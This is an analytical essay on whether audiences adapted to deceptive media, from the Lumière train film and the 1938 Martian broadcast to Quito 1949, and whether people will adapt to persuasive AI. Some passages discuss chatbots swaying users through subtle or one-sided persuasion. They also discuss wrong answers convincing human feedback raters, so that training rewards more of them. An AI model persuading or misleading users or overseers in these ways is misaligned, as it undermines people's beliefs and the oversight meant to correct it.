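# Did societies adapt to deceptive new media, and will people adapt to persuasive AI?

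## The argument that people adapt to new media

According to the adaptation argument, people learned to cope with earlier deceptive media and will therefore learn to cope with persuasive artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters usually cite photography, particularly Photoshop, the image-editing program Adobe released in 1990. They have applied the argument to deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or sound recordings made with AI, and more recently to chatbots. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the content is true. Deception is narrower and means causing someone to hold a false belief on purpose. If the argument is right, governments and AI companies can rely on ordinary experience to provide much of the protection people need, but waiting for people to learn could cause serious harm if it is wrong.

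Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a widely reported version of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley had asked him about a research paper on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In the paper, a model trained on the news that particular groups consume could predict how those groups would answer opinion surveys. Hawley wanted to know whether a campaign or foreign government could use such predictions to work out what would move voters. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern, but he also thought that people adapt fast. He recalled that photoshopped images had fooled people for a while, and that they then "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped."

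Altman's full answer is less reassuring than the Photoshop comparison alone. He said AI would be "like that, but on steroids", because it is interactive and can model the person it is talking to. He thought coping would require "a combination of companies doing the right thing, regulation and public education." In his written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reprints, he added that people and institutions need time to adjust to more capable AI, and that this is one reason to release it gradually. So Altman believed both that the public learns quickly and that it needs help, but the first belief is repeated more often. PetaPixel's *DALL-E Boss Expects AI Will be Like Photoshop on ‘Steroids’* reported the remark as a comparison between Photoshop and AI images, although Hawley had asked about language models that steer opinion.

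### Thierer's case for resilience

Ten years earlier, Adam Thierer, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy institute at George Mason University, had made the general case at length. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially to young people's use of them. His examples run from dime novels and comic books to video games and social networks. He feared that panic would lead to a precautionary principle, under which nobody may use an innovation until its developers prove it harmless.

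Thierer had two main objections to that principle. The first, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that an innovator can never prove that an innovation is harmless, so a strict rule would block everything. The second draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies learn what is dangerous by trial and error, so a rule that forbids trials would also prevent that learning.

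Thierer set out four possible responses to a risky technology. Prohibition bans it. Anticipatory regulation restricts its uses in advance. Resiliency prepares people through education, labelling, transparency and tools they can use themselves. Adaptation leaves people to adjust through experience, coping habits and social norms. Societies rely on adaptation for hammers and prohibition for uranium. For information technology, Thierer wanted a presumption in favour of resiliency and adaptation rather than precaution, with exceptions where there is evidence of clear harm or market failure. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) extended his diagnosis to AI and described 2023 and early 2024 as banner years for panics about it.

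Thierer's detailed cases are child safety, privacy, cybersecurity and market power, and none of them concerns an audience that believed something false and later learned to see through it. He also left the question of why panics pass for future study. Possible explanations are that new technologies arrive so fast that each fear crowds out the last, that journalists lose interest, or that people learn to accommodate the change. Only the last of these would support the adaptation argument.

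Even where people did adjust to a new technology, that may not show that it became less harmful. Thierer's favourite example is Gmail, Google's email service. In 2004 some privacy campaigners wanted to stop Google from scanning messages to choose advertisements. By mid-2012 about 425 million people used the service, and Thierer concluded that they had adapted their expectations of privacy. He was probably right, but people had stopped minding the scanning even though it was no less intrusive. In a 2014 essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer quoted the critic Michael Sacasas, who argued that getting used to a change does not show that the change was harmless. Thierer agreed, and replied that how people "muddle through" still deserves study. His case study in that essay was the camera, which had alarmed the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis in 1890 as an invasion of private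 life, so it too concerned privacy rather than forgery.

### The premises

The fullest version that does deal with forgery is by Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* (2019) he recalled that *Newsweek* had warned in 1990 of a future in which governments could deny any photograph. The predicted crisis never came, he argued, because "society caught on and adapted to the technology", and he expected much the same with deepfakes. Put together with Altman's remark, the reasoning goes like this:

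1. Audiences fell for deception when a medium was new.
2. Experience soon taught them to judge it.
3. Their own judgement, more than laws or editors, protected them.
4. Persuasive AI resembles those media in what matters for learning.

Therefore users of AI, and the people who oversee it, will come to trust it about as much as it deserves.

Few people have defended all four premises together. Altman would not accept premise 3, given what he said about regulation. But the reassuring conclusion depends on all four, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

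The argument depends on Premise 1 for its starting point. If audiences were never very gullible about a new medium, their later composure is not evidence that they learned. It would be comforting if people were hard to fool all along, but that is a different argument. Mike Masnick comes close to it in an August 2026 post in Techdirt's *deepfakes* archive, where he complains that the European Union's AI Act is "aimed at a threat that never really materialized." If the threat never materialized, people could not have learned from it. The Photoshop example has a further problem with its starting point. The University of Leeds' *Deepfakes* article notes that people were manipulating photographs long before 1990, so faked pictures were not new to Photoshop's first audience.

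Westling supports premise 2 with a series of scandals. In June 1994 *Time* magazine darkened the police photograph of O.J. Simpson on its cover, and the public was furious. Later, families heard about photo editing when health organisations warned that retouched fashion models were encouraging eating disorders. These episodes plausibly taught people something, but the Simpson case was an unusually good lesson because most deceptions do not appear alongside the original. *Newsweek* ran the same photograph unaltered, so shoppers could compare the two versions on supermarket shelves.

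Westling summed up premise 3 by writing that no major regulation was needed and that "society adapted on its own." His examples support the first claim better than the second, because they show organizations acting without legislation, not readers getting better at judging pictures. Publishers adopted policies on altered images. The *Los Angeles Times* fired a staff member who had altered pictures from the Iraq War. Reddit, the discussion site where deepfakes got their name, banned the forum where users shared them.

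Premise 4 extends the argument from the past to the future, and it depends heavily on the words "what matters for learning." Trial and error works well when learners find out about their errors. Thierer liked the example of playgrounds, where children who are free to climb learn to handle heights. A child who falls off a climbing frame knows it at once, but a person whom a chatbot has talked into a false belief may never find out, and so never learn from the mistake. Learning is also easier when the thing to be learned stays the same. Westling expected clumsy deepfakes from phone apps to educate the public, as clumsy photo edits had. Clumsy deepfakes can teach people that fakes exist, but they can teach people to recognise better fakes only as long as those share the same flaws. Westling granted that the cases differ in some ways, since anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake and news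 now spreads much faster than in the 1990s.

The conclusion has to cover overseers as well as users. Overseers are the people who rate, test, audit or approve an AI system or its work, and companies build their judgements into the product. In his written testimony, Altman described human feedback on the model's responses as OpenAI's main method, after initial training, for shaping the behaviour of GPT-4, then its most advanced model. If a wrong answer persuades the person giving feedback, the company trains its model to produce more answers like it.

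### Discernment, suspicion and protection

"Adaptation" in this debate can mean three things. People may have become better at telling true items from false ones, which is called discernment. They may have become more suspicious of everything. Or they may not have changed, while institutions kept most fakes away from them.

Westling imagines a forged video in which a politician appears to accept a bribe just before an election. A discerning voter would reject the forgery but still accept a genuine recording of a bribe, while a merely suspicious voter would reject the forgery but also be more likely to reject the genuine recording. Westling acknowledges the fear that if nobody can tell a fake video from a real one, anyone can deny what they did on film. A voter protected by good institutions may be no better than others at spotting forgeries, but she never sees this one because an editor checked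 where it came from and refused to run it.

Altman's wording, that people understood images *might* be photoshopped, describes suspicion better than discernment. The R Street Institute's *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver* (2020) quotes Westling giving the same explanation, that Photoshop did not kill trust in large part because people "broadly became aware of the technology." People can be aware of the technology without being able to identify which pictures are fake, an ability that experiments on edited photographs have tested directly. Westling seems to think they don't need that ability, since aware readers turn to other clues, such as the reputation of the source. That is a kind of discernment, but it depends on there being sources with reputations to protect.

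In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues against some writers' fear that deepfakes will end our ability to learn from recordings. He says viewers never relied on the camera alone, and compares a recording to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, usually without thinking about them. Someone who learns from a news photograph likewise depends on a profession with rules about what its members may do to a picture. To explain why digital editing caused no catastrophe, he quotes another philosopher, Dominic Lopes, who writes that among people who use photographs as evidence, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished."

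Habgood-Coote and Westling both want to calm the panic about deepfakes, and both think history supports them. But if Habgood-Coote is right about why societies coped with deceptive photographs, premise 3 is false, because photographers learned what would get them fired more than the public learned to judge photographs. This matters for AI because institutions can protect people only from what they oversee, and no newspaper editor checks a chatbot's replies in a private conversation before the user reads them. The company that runs the chatbot could do some of that checking, but it would be policing its own product.

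### Being fooled and being moved

The Photoshop comparison also conflates two effects that a medium can have. It can deceive people, as when someone takes an edited picture for an untouched one, and it can influence people who know what they are looking at. Filmgoers cry at the deaths of characters who they know are played by actors, and shoppers buy products after seeing what they know are advertisements.

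Learning about a medium can help people avoid mistaking it for something else, but there is much less reason to expect it to stop them from being persuaded. Altman sensibly told the senators that people need to know when they are talking to an AI, but a user who opens a chatbot already knows this and can still be persuaded. In reply, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, cited a study in which working with an opinionated language model changed users' views, and warned of "subtle manipulation" that people may not notice. An AI could even shift opinions by stating only true facts chosen from one side, so a reader who checked every sentence would find nothing false.

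### How to measure discernment and suspicion

Where there are true and false items to judge, psychologists can separate discernment from suspicion with signal detection theory. Researchers first used it to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to headlines. Participants read a mixture of real and fake news and say which is which. Let H be the share of true items that a person believes, and F the share of false items that the same person believes. Then

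d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard-deviation units on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1.

In the model behind the formulas, every item strikes the reader as more or less believable. True items form one bell curve along that scale and false items form another, usually lower down and overlapping with the first. The distance between the peaks is d′, the measure of discernment. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the reader cannot tell true items from false ones. Someone who believes 99% of true items and 1% of false ones has a d′ of 4.65, which is close to perfect. The reader believes items that fall above a cut-off called the criterion, or c, and psychologists call its position a response bias. A c of zero is neutral, a positive c means that she is reluctant to believe things, and a negative c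 means that she believes them readily. A person who believes 99% of everything has a c of −2.33 and a d′ of zero. The standard version assumes that both curves are equally wide, but variants allow for different widths.

Suppose a reader believes 75% of true items and 35% of false ones. Then z(H) is about 0.67 and z(F) about −0.39, so her d′ is about 1.06 and her c about −0.14. She can tell the two apart moderately well and leans slightly towards belief. Now suppose that a run of stories about fakes makes her warier, raising c to 0.3, while d′ stays the same. Her new rates of belief follow from z(H), which is d′/2 − c, or 0.23, and z(F), which is −d′/2 − c, or −0.83. The table compares her with a reader whose false beliefs fall by the same amount but who still believes as many true items as before.

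| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| After becoming more suspicious | 59% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| After becoming more discerning | 75% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.08 |

Out of 100 true and 100 false items, the suspicious reader now believes 15 fewer of the false ones but also 16 fewer of the true ones, so her correct verdicts fall from 140 to 139. The discerning reader gets 155 right. Researchers who tested only false items would give both readers the same score and report success in both cases.

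In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng insist that experiments include true items as well as false ones, so that researchers can distinguish discernment from general suspicion. They describe a study in which American partisans judged whether political claims were true with considerable accuracy. The participants were much less willing to share claims than to judge them true, but they were about as likely to share a false claim as a true one. Some training against misinformation may likewise make people more suspicious without making them more discerning, since one reanalysis of games designed for such training attributed their effect to suspicion.

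A single figure for c can also hide bias, because the criterion often depends on whose side a claim favours. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues treat this "myside bias" as a third factor alongside discernment and overall suspicion in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (2026). A public that had learned to say "that's probably fake" only about unwelcome news would look more cautious on average, but that is probably not the adaptation Altman had in mind.

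### Calibration

The conclusion of the adaptation argument is about trust in a source, which neither d′ nor c fully measures. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a source and how often the source deserves that trust. If a chatbot's answers about tax law are right 90% of the time, a well-calibrated user is about 90% confident in them. If its answers about local history are right 60% of the time, her confidence in those should be about 60%.

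She could trust the source the right amount without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If she gives every tax answer the same 90% confidence because she has no idea which ones are wrong, her trust matches the source's accuracy, but she cannot catch a single error. An accountant, by contrast, might rank the answers well by reliability and still trust them far too little overall. How well people judge can also differ from how well they know when their judgement is right. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* measured the two separately in American readers and found that Democrats were better at telling true headlines from false ones but did not have a better sense of when they were right.

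Being suspicious is not enough to be well calibrated, because the right amount of suspicion depends on the source. When half of the items are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a c of zero gives the most correct verdicts. When nine in ten are true, the reader from the table, with her d′ of 1.06, does best with a c of about −2.1. She would then believe nearly everything, including about 94% of the false items, because greater suspicion would lead her to reject more additional true items than false ones. That may be acceptable for someone looking up restaurant opening hours, but not for an overseer whose job is to find the false items. Only better discernment or an outside check would let the overseer catch more of them without rejecting more true items.

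A person's trust in an AI can also become miscalibrated because the AI changes. A user may learn over several months how far to trust a chatbot, and then the company replaces the model. If the new model makes fewer mistakes but argues for them more convincingly, her old level of trust is out of date, and the mistakes she could have learned this from are harder to notice.

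## Did early audiences panic? The train film, the Martian broadcast and other stories

The two best-known stories about gullible audiences describe much more panic than historians found when they went back to the records. In one, Parisians at an early film show run from the picture of an approaching train. In the other, Americans flee their homes in 1938 because a radio play has convinced them that Martians have landed. At face value, both stories support premise 1 of the adaptation argument, that audiences fell for deception when a medium was new. They also appear to support premise 2, since nobody now runs from trains on screens.

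### The train film

The film is *L'arrivée du train à La Ciotat*, fifty seconds of a steam train pulling into a station on the French Mediterranean coast. Louis Lumière shot it with the Cinématographe, the machine he and his brother Auguste used for both filming and projecting. In the usual version of the story, the brothers showed the film at their first commercial screening, in the basement of the Grand Café in Paris on 28 December 1895, and the audience stampeded.

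The dates rule that version out. Loiperdinger (2004), in *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, reports that no train film was on the programme that day. The earliest mention of one is in a Lyon newspaper of 26 January 1896. There were three versions of the La Ciotat film, and Lumière shot the best-known one in the summer of 1897, about a year and a half after Parisians began going to film shows.

Train films did draw crowds in 1896, so a panic could have happened later than the legend has it. Loiperdinger, a German film scholar, looked for evidence of one in the literature on the Grand Café screenings and in the Lumière brothers' published letters, and a researcher in Paris checked the police files for him. They found none. The lack of records carries some weight here, though it often wouldn't, because the room was cramped and hard to leave. It was at the bottom of a steep staircase, with 180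 seats and standing room for 30 or 40 more people, and every half hour one audience pushed its way out while the next pushed in. People stampeding up those stairs would have hurt one another, and the police and the newspapers would have noticed.

Loiperdinger has also projected films with an original Cinématographe. The picture is only about eight feet wide and flickers heavily. In the Grand Café, the machine rattled just behind the audience, and the train on the screen was grey and silent. He thinks hardly anyone could have mistaken it for a real one.

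Reviews from 1896 suggest how the legend began. Félix Regnault, a scientist writing in the magazine *L'Illustration*, said that the locomotive grew until it seemed as if it would crush the audience. He also complained about glaring spots and jittery scenes, so he knew he was looking at a projected image. The Russian writer Maxim Gorky imagined the train tearing his readers into sacks of flesh and splintered bone, then added, "But this, too, is but a train of shadows." Loiperdinger thinks later writers dropped the "as if" and turned a figure of speech into a report of what audiences did.

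The Sketch's *A Wonderful Invention*, published in London on 18 March 1896, is an unsigned account of a film show at the Empire Theatre. As the train rushed in, the writer thought of railway accidents, and he and most of the people in the front rows shifted uneasily in their seats. The audience then applauded until the projectionist ran the film again, which people who had just feared for their lives would hardly have done. Atlas Obscura's *Did a Silent Film About a Train Really Cause Audiences to Stampede?*, which retells Loiperdinger's argument, goes too far when it says that no contemporary accounts of audience reactions survive.

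Stephen Bottomore, a historian of early cinema, gathered many more such accounts for *The Panicking Audience?* (1999). He found plenty of first-hand reports of spectators who were startled or frightened, but no confirmed case of anyone believing the train was real. Some of the more dramatic reports came from people who made money from film shows. Albert E. Smith, a founder of the American film company Vitagraph, wrote in his memoirs that two women had fainted at a train film and that the theatre afterwards kept an ambulance at the door. Bottomore suspects that this was a publicity stunt.

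Viewers could flinch at the train without believing it was real, because people duck from something coming at their faces before they have time to form an opinion about it. This film was good at producing that response. A camera exaggerates how fast a near object grows, so the train seems to speed up on the screen while it is actually braking. The film historian Tom Gunning compares the experience to a roller coaster, whose passengers scream although they trust the rails. Audiences probably did flinch less as they saw more films, but this kind of adaptation did not make them better at telling what was real, because they had known from the start that there was no train in the room.

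Film-makers were soon joking about spectators who ran from the train. In 1901 the British film-maker Robert W. Paul made a comedy in which a countryman at a film show runs from an approaching train on the screen, and Edison's company copied it the next year as *Uncle Josh at the Moving Picture Show*. The joke works only if the audience thinks itself cleverer than the countryman. The best witness for the legend is Gustav Schönwald, a projectionist in Berlin in 1896, who recalled viewers fleeing their seats. But he wrote this in 1916, when comedies had been showing the scene for fifteen years. Loiperdinger told Atlas Obscura that the anecdote is "balm for the souls" of later audiences, because it lets them feel less naive than their great-grandparents.

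### The Martian broadcast

The evidence about the radio play is better, and some listeners were deceived. On Sunday 30 October 1938, the CBS network broadcast an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* by the 23-year-old actor and director Orson Welles. For most of the first part, listeners heard what seemed to be dance music, interrupted by bulletins about explosions on Mars, a strange object in a New Jersey field and finally the destruction of New York. CBS identified the play as fiction four times during the hour, but the second announcement came more than half an hour in, after the Martians had reached New York. The next day's newspapers reported mass hysteria and, according to Michigan Public (2015), alleged that hundreds of thousands of people had believed in the invasion.

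#### How many people listened

The ratings company C. E. Hooper telephoned about 5,000 households that evening to ask what they were listening to. About 2% were listening to Welles, and none of them described the program as a news broadcast. Somewhat under 30 million American homes had a radio in 1938, so 2% would be a little over half a million homes, or very roughly 1.5 million people if two or three listened in each.

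Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, arrived at a far larger number. Cantril (1940), in *The Invasion from Mars*, estimated that at least 6 million people had listened and that 1.2 million of them had been "frightened," "disturbed" or "excited." He relied largely on a national poll that George Gallup's institute took about six weeks after the broadcast. In the poll, 28% of those who had heard the play said that they had taken it for news, and about 70% of that group said that it had frightened or disturbed them. The 1.2 million comes from multiplying these figures together:

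6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million

The same percentages applied to an audience of 1.5 million would give about 300,000.

Both methods had faults. Hooper could reach only homes with telephones, which left out many poor and rural families, and a call at ten past eight would miss someone who tuned in at half past. Gallup's interviewers reached people without telephones, but they were asking about an event that newspapers had covered in some 12,500 articles within three weeks. That publicity may have led some people to believe wrongly that they had heard the play, or to remember being more alarmed than they were. Hooper's survey is probably the better guide to the size of the audience because it didn't rely on memory.

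Hooper's survey is weaker evidence about belief. Two per cent of 5,000 is about 100 households. If 28% of them had taken the play for news when the telephone rang, about 28 should have said they were listening to news, and none did. However, Hooper asked people what they were listening to, not whether they thought it was true. Some of the calls must also have come before the Martians appeared in the play, and people rushing to leave home would not have stopped to answer a survey.

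#### What frightened people did

In *'War of the Worlds' radio panic was overstated* (2010), media historian Campbell objects that Cantril never explained how "frightened" differed from "disturbed" or "excited", and that a horror film can make someone feel all three without causing a panic. Cantril also did not estimate how many people acted on their feelings. Campbell adds that a nationwide panic would have killed and injured many people, yet no deaths were attributed to the broadcast.

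Readers of Cantril's study soon added details he had not given. Time's *Radio*, a review of the book, described his 1.2 million as listeners who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. The publisher's summary of the book is more careful and puts the number who ran into the street, drove away or called the police at several thousand. Even among these, people who called the police for information were not necessarily panicking.

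Cantril's choice of interviewees also made panic seem more typical than it was. His team interviewed 135 people in detail, mostly in New Jersey, and picked more than 100 of them because the broadcast had upset them. This method suited Cantril's main question, why some people believed the play and others did not, but it could not show how common belief was. The vivid passages that people remember came from these interviews. *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) notes that Cantril found only a small percentage of "panic" responses, far fewer than popular accounts suggest. In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, the media historians Pooley and Socolow therefore call his book a "misremembered classic."

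For his book *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters that people had written to Welles, CBS and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated radio. Roughly 27% came from frightened listeners or people who had seen others panic. Six writers said they had fled their homes, and at least thirteen more had been ready to. According to Socolow's review in Reason, *Fake News and False Memories*, most of the writers wanted to complain about how gullible other people were. The total was not large for the time, since a single frightening episode of the radio series *Lights Out* had brought in 50,000 letters.

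Letters are not a random sample. Listeners who fled may not have wanted to tell CBS about it, while those with a grievance had good reason to write, so six in 1,974 is not a reliable estimate of the share of listeners who fled. But if crowds had fled, we would expect more letters from people who had joined them or seen them go.

#### Who gained from the story

Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic, because radio had taken some of their advertising during the Depression. Pooley and Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that the papers used the broadcast to persuade advertisers and regulators that radio was an irresponsible source of news. WNYC interviewed Socolow that week and quoted their conclusion that there had been "no widespread freak-out."

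Schwartz is just as critical of the reporting, but doubts that rivalry explains it. By the late 1930s newspapers owned nearly a third of American radio stations, so many publishers would have been attacking an industry they had a stake in. Campbell's account of the night suggests a simpler explanation, which is that editors had to depend on the Associated Press. The play ran from eight to nine on a Sunday evening, when newsrooms were thinly staffed and morning papers were close to their deadlines. The agency gathered short anecdotes from its bureaus around the country. A few frightened people in each of many places made an impressive list, and no editor could check that night how many people had stayed calm. Rivalry may have made the papers more willing to believe the story, but they could have got it wrong without that motive.

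CBS, by contrast, stood to benefit if the panic was small. Socolow's *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* describes how Frank Stanton, a young CBS executive, heard the play at home, thought it a bit too realistic and hurried to the office. There he telephoned his friend Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist. Stanton was worried about the government's reaction, according to a passage from Socolow reproduced by Serendip Studio. He and Lazarsfeld wrote a short questionnaire, and a survey firm put it to people across the country over the next 24 hours. CBS restricts access to its archives, so historians know the results only through Cantril's book. Stanton, who later became president of CBS, used to say that most people never heard the show, and he was right.

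#### Fooled but not panicking

Pooley and Socolow wrote that "almost nobody was fooled." Schwartz thinks the play briefly misled a significant part of its audience, but that very few of them fled. This disagreement matters more to the adaptation argument than how many people fled, because premise 1 is about deception, and people can be deceived without fleeing. If Schwartz is right, as the letters and the poll suggest, the broadcast gives the premise some support.

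The listeners' mistake was less foolish than the legend suggests. The Princeton researchers found that fewer than a third of the frightened listeners understood the invaders to be Martians. Most thought that the Germans were attacking or that there had been a natural disaster. A month earlier, during the Munich crisis, radio bulletins had interrupted programmes with real news of a possible war in Europe. These listeners trusted a kind of announcement that had usually been reliable, so their trust was fairly well calibrated, even though this broadcast misled them. Many telephoned the police, a newspaper or CBS to ask whether the reports were true, and found out within the hour that they were not.

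### The Moon, the telegram and the popcorn

Hoaxes test premise 1 more directly, because their makers wanted people to believe them. In August 1835 the New York *Sun*, a cheap daily, ran a series of articles claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen life on the Moon through a new telescope, including winged creatures that looked like people. Socolow mentions this Great Moon Hoax in *Reason* to show that fake news is older than broadcasting.

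Many readers probably believed the *Sun*'s Moon hoax. Herschel was a real and famous astronomer then working in South Africa, and New Yorkers could not easily check what he had seen. But it is hard to say how many believed it. The *Sun* boasted of its sales, but sales figures don't distinguish readers who were convinced from those who bought the paper to laugh at the story. Edgar Allan Poe wrote that not one person in ten had doubted it, but he was writing in 1846, eleven years later. He also had a stake in the matter, because he had published his own tale of a journey to the Moon a few weeks before the hoax and had suspected the *Sun* of stealing his idea.

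In the next story, even the newspapers' power over the public may be invented. Early in 1897, the story goes, the illustrator Frederic Remington cabled the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst from Havana that all was quiet in Cuba and there would be no war. Hearst supposedly replied, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." The United States went to war with Spain over Cuba the following year, so the reply looks like proof that a newspaper could persuade a country to go to war.

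The only source for the exchange is a 1901 memoir by the journalist James Creelman, who was in Europe at the time and told the story to praise Hearst's energy. Nobody has produced the telegrams, and Hearst denied sending his. The message attributed to Remington also makes little sense, because Cubans had been fighting Spanish rule since 1895 and Hearst had sent him to Cuba to draw that war. Campbell counts the story among the leading myths about the press, and thinks Welles helped to entrench it with his film *Citizen Kane*.

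James Vicary, an American market researcher, made up similar evidence about advertising. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice, and that popcorn sales had risen by about 58% and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. He was trying to sell the technique. In 1962 he admitted to the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. His victims were the journalists, politicians and worried citizens who believed him, not the cinema audience. People who later stopped fearing hidden messages did so because they had learned that the experiment was worthless, not because they had become more resistant to such messages.

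### Quito, 1949

One radio play did end in deaths. On the evening of 12 February 1949, Radio Quito interrupted a concert by a popular Ecuadorian duo to report that invaders had destroyed the town of Latacunga and were heading for the capital. Leonardo Páez, the station's artistic director, had adapted *The War of the Worlds* with a Chilean colleague who used the name Eduardo Alcaraz. Radio Ambulante's *The Extraterrestrials* (2024) describes how actors played the minister of defence and the mayor, who told women and children to leave for higher ground. Páez played a reporter, and the announcer said the Martians had disintegrated him.

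After about 15 minutes, the staff learned that people were running through the streets and announced that the programme was fiction. An angry crowd then marched to the building that the station shared with its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, threw stones and set it on fire with people inside. An Associated Press report in the Herald-Journal, *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), gave at least six dead and 15 injured, and said that soldiers had used tanks and tear gas to restore order. *Los restos de la memoria* (Rodrigo-Mendizábal, 2021) also gives six deaths, while Radiolab's *Could It Happen Again? (And Again?)* gives at least seven and Time gives 15.

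The fire and the deaths are certain, but the evidence for the panic before them is uneven. Several of the witnesses in Radio Ambulante were children in 1949 and gave their accounts about seventy years later. Some of the most colourful details, such as people burning their savings, come from a novel that Páez published in 1982, after he was prosecuted and acquitted. Rodrigo-Mendizábal reads the novel partly as Páez's attempt to redeem himself. Still, the witnesses agree that families prayed, hid or ran, and the crowd probably would not have burned down the radio station if nobody had believed the play.

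Ecuador had had radio stations since 1929, but according to Rodrigo-Mendizábal, a play in the form of news bulletins was new to Quito. The listeners who were deceived knew Radio Quito well, and it was one of the stations people trusted most for news. The subject was also close to home, because Peru had invaded Ecuador in 1941 and taken territory in the Amazon, and another invasion seemed possible. The script dwelt on an enemy with superior weapons and an army whose rifles had failed.

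The famous American broadcast of 1938 did not keep these listeners from being fooled either. Guillermo Villalba, who acted in the later broadcast, told Radio Ambulante that the people in the studio could not imagine anyone believing it, because Wells's novel was well known, people had heard what happened in New York eleven years earlier, and an orange drink called Orangine was sponsoring the programme. Either the listeners knew less about 1938 than the cast assumed, or knowing about it did not help them recognise the same trick in Spanish with local place names.

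The killing came after people had learned that the broadcast was a play and were furious. José Laso, who was ten and listening at home, remembered the announcer begging for help as the building burned, and said that people thought this was part of the play. If his memory is right, those listeners had become more suspicious of Radio Quito but no better at judging what was true, since they had believed a false emergency at nine o'clock and disbelieved a real one soon afterwards.

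There were other repeats besides Quito. The Miami Herald cites a *Newsweek* report that a version in Chile in 1944 panicked thousands and gave an electrician a fatal heart attack. *Newsweek*, which wrote of a "gullible citizenry", may have been as careless as the American papers were in 1938. Radiolab describes another version in Buffalo, New York, in the 1960s. The repeats are evidence against the claim that a whole society learns from one notorious case and passes the lesson on. They do not prove that people fail to learn from their own mistakes, because most of these listeners had probably never been fooled by such a play before.

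### What debunking does to the argument

To show that people adapted, we would need to know how often audiences were deceived when a medium was new and how often comparable material deceived them later. None of these stories provides both figures. Early film audiences knew the train wasn't real, despite the legend, so that story doesn't show that people became harder to fool. For the Martian broadcast, there is a rough estimate of how many people were misled that evening, but no later test of the same people. Nobody knows how many readers of the *Sun* believed in the winged creatures in 1835, let alone whether they were harder to fool ten years later.

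The evidence supports neither the legend of panicking audiences nor the claim that people were sensible all along and will be sensible about AI. Audiences at the Lumières' shows could easily tell that they were watching a film, because they had bought tickets and could hear the projector behind them. Many people were fooled when the fiction was harder to recognize, as in Quito. Writers who cite the Martian panic as a warning about the power of the media make the same mistake as those who cite it for reassurance, since both rely on the legend that the public was helpless in 1938.

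The two most famous cases are also poor examples of deliberate deception. The Lumières were demonstrating a machine. Welles wanted his play to sound real, but he told reporters the next day that he had expected nothing unusual. He was not trying to change anyone's vote or make them hate their neighbours. The programme ended with a joke about Halloween, so he gave the trick away within the hour, which a propagandist has no reason to do.

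## What propaganda in print, film and radio did

Propaganda can do harm even when no one mistakes it for something else. Germans who heard Adolf Hitler on the radio in February 1933 knew a politician was asking for their votes, and Americans who saw the Ku Klux Klan ride to the rescue in *The Birth of a Nation* knew they were watching actors. Economists have tried to estimate how many of these people acted differently as a result. Several estimates are large, though critics dispute some of them. Other researchers have found that political messages hardly change anyone's vote. It is harder to find out whether the effects faded as audiences gained experience, as premise 2 of the adaptation argument suggests.

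### The persuasion rate

If a television channel adds half a point to a party's vote, it may have had a weak effect on many viewers or a strong effect on a few. Researchers distinguish these cases with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moved. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of studies done outside the laboratory, calculate it as

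f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is a group with access to the message, and C is a comparison group with less access or none. In each group, y is the share that did what the message urged, and e is the share that the message reached. The last term, y0, is the share who would have done it without any message.

Suppose that a party's vote share is 2 percentage points higher in towns that can receive a radio station than in similar towns that can't. In the towns with reception, 40% of voters listen to the station, and half of all voters in both groups would support the party without it. Out of 1,000 voters in a town with reception, 400 listen, and about 200 of those would not otherwise support the party. The station gains the party 20 votes, so it persuades about 10% of those 200 people. This percentage is called the persuasion rate, and it is calculated as 0.02 divided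 by 0.40, divided by 0.50.

Results that look very different can have similar persuasion rates. In the 2000 presidential election, Fox News raised the Republican vote by about 0.4 points in towns where cable companies had added the channel. In a Virginia election five years later, researchers gave some households free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*, and the reported Democratic vote rose by 11.2 points. The persuasion rates were closer, at 11.6% and 20%, because few people in the Fox towns watched the channel. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the usual rate for partisan news at 10 to 20%. These figures may be somewhat high, since *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people a message persuaded.

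### German radio before and after Hitler

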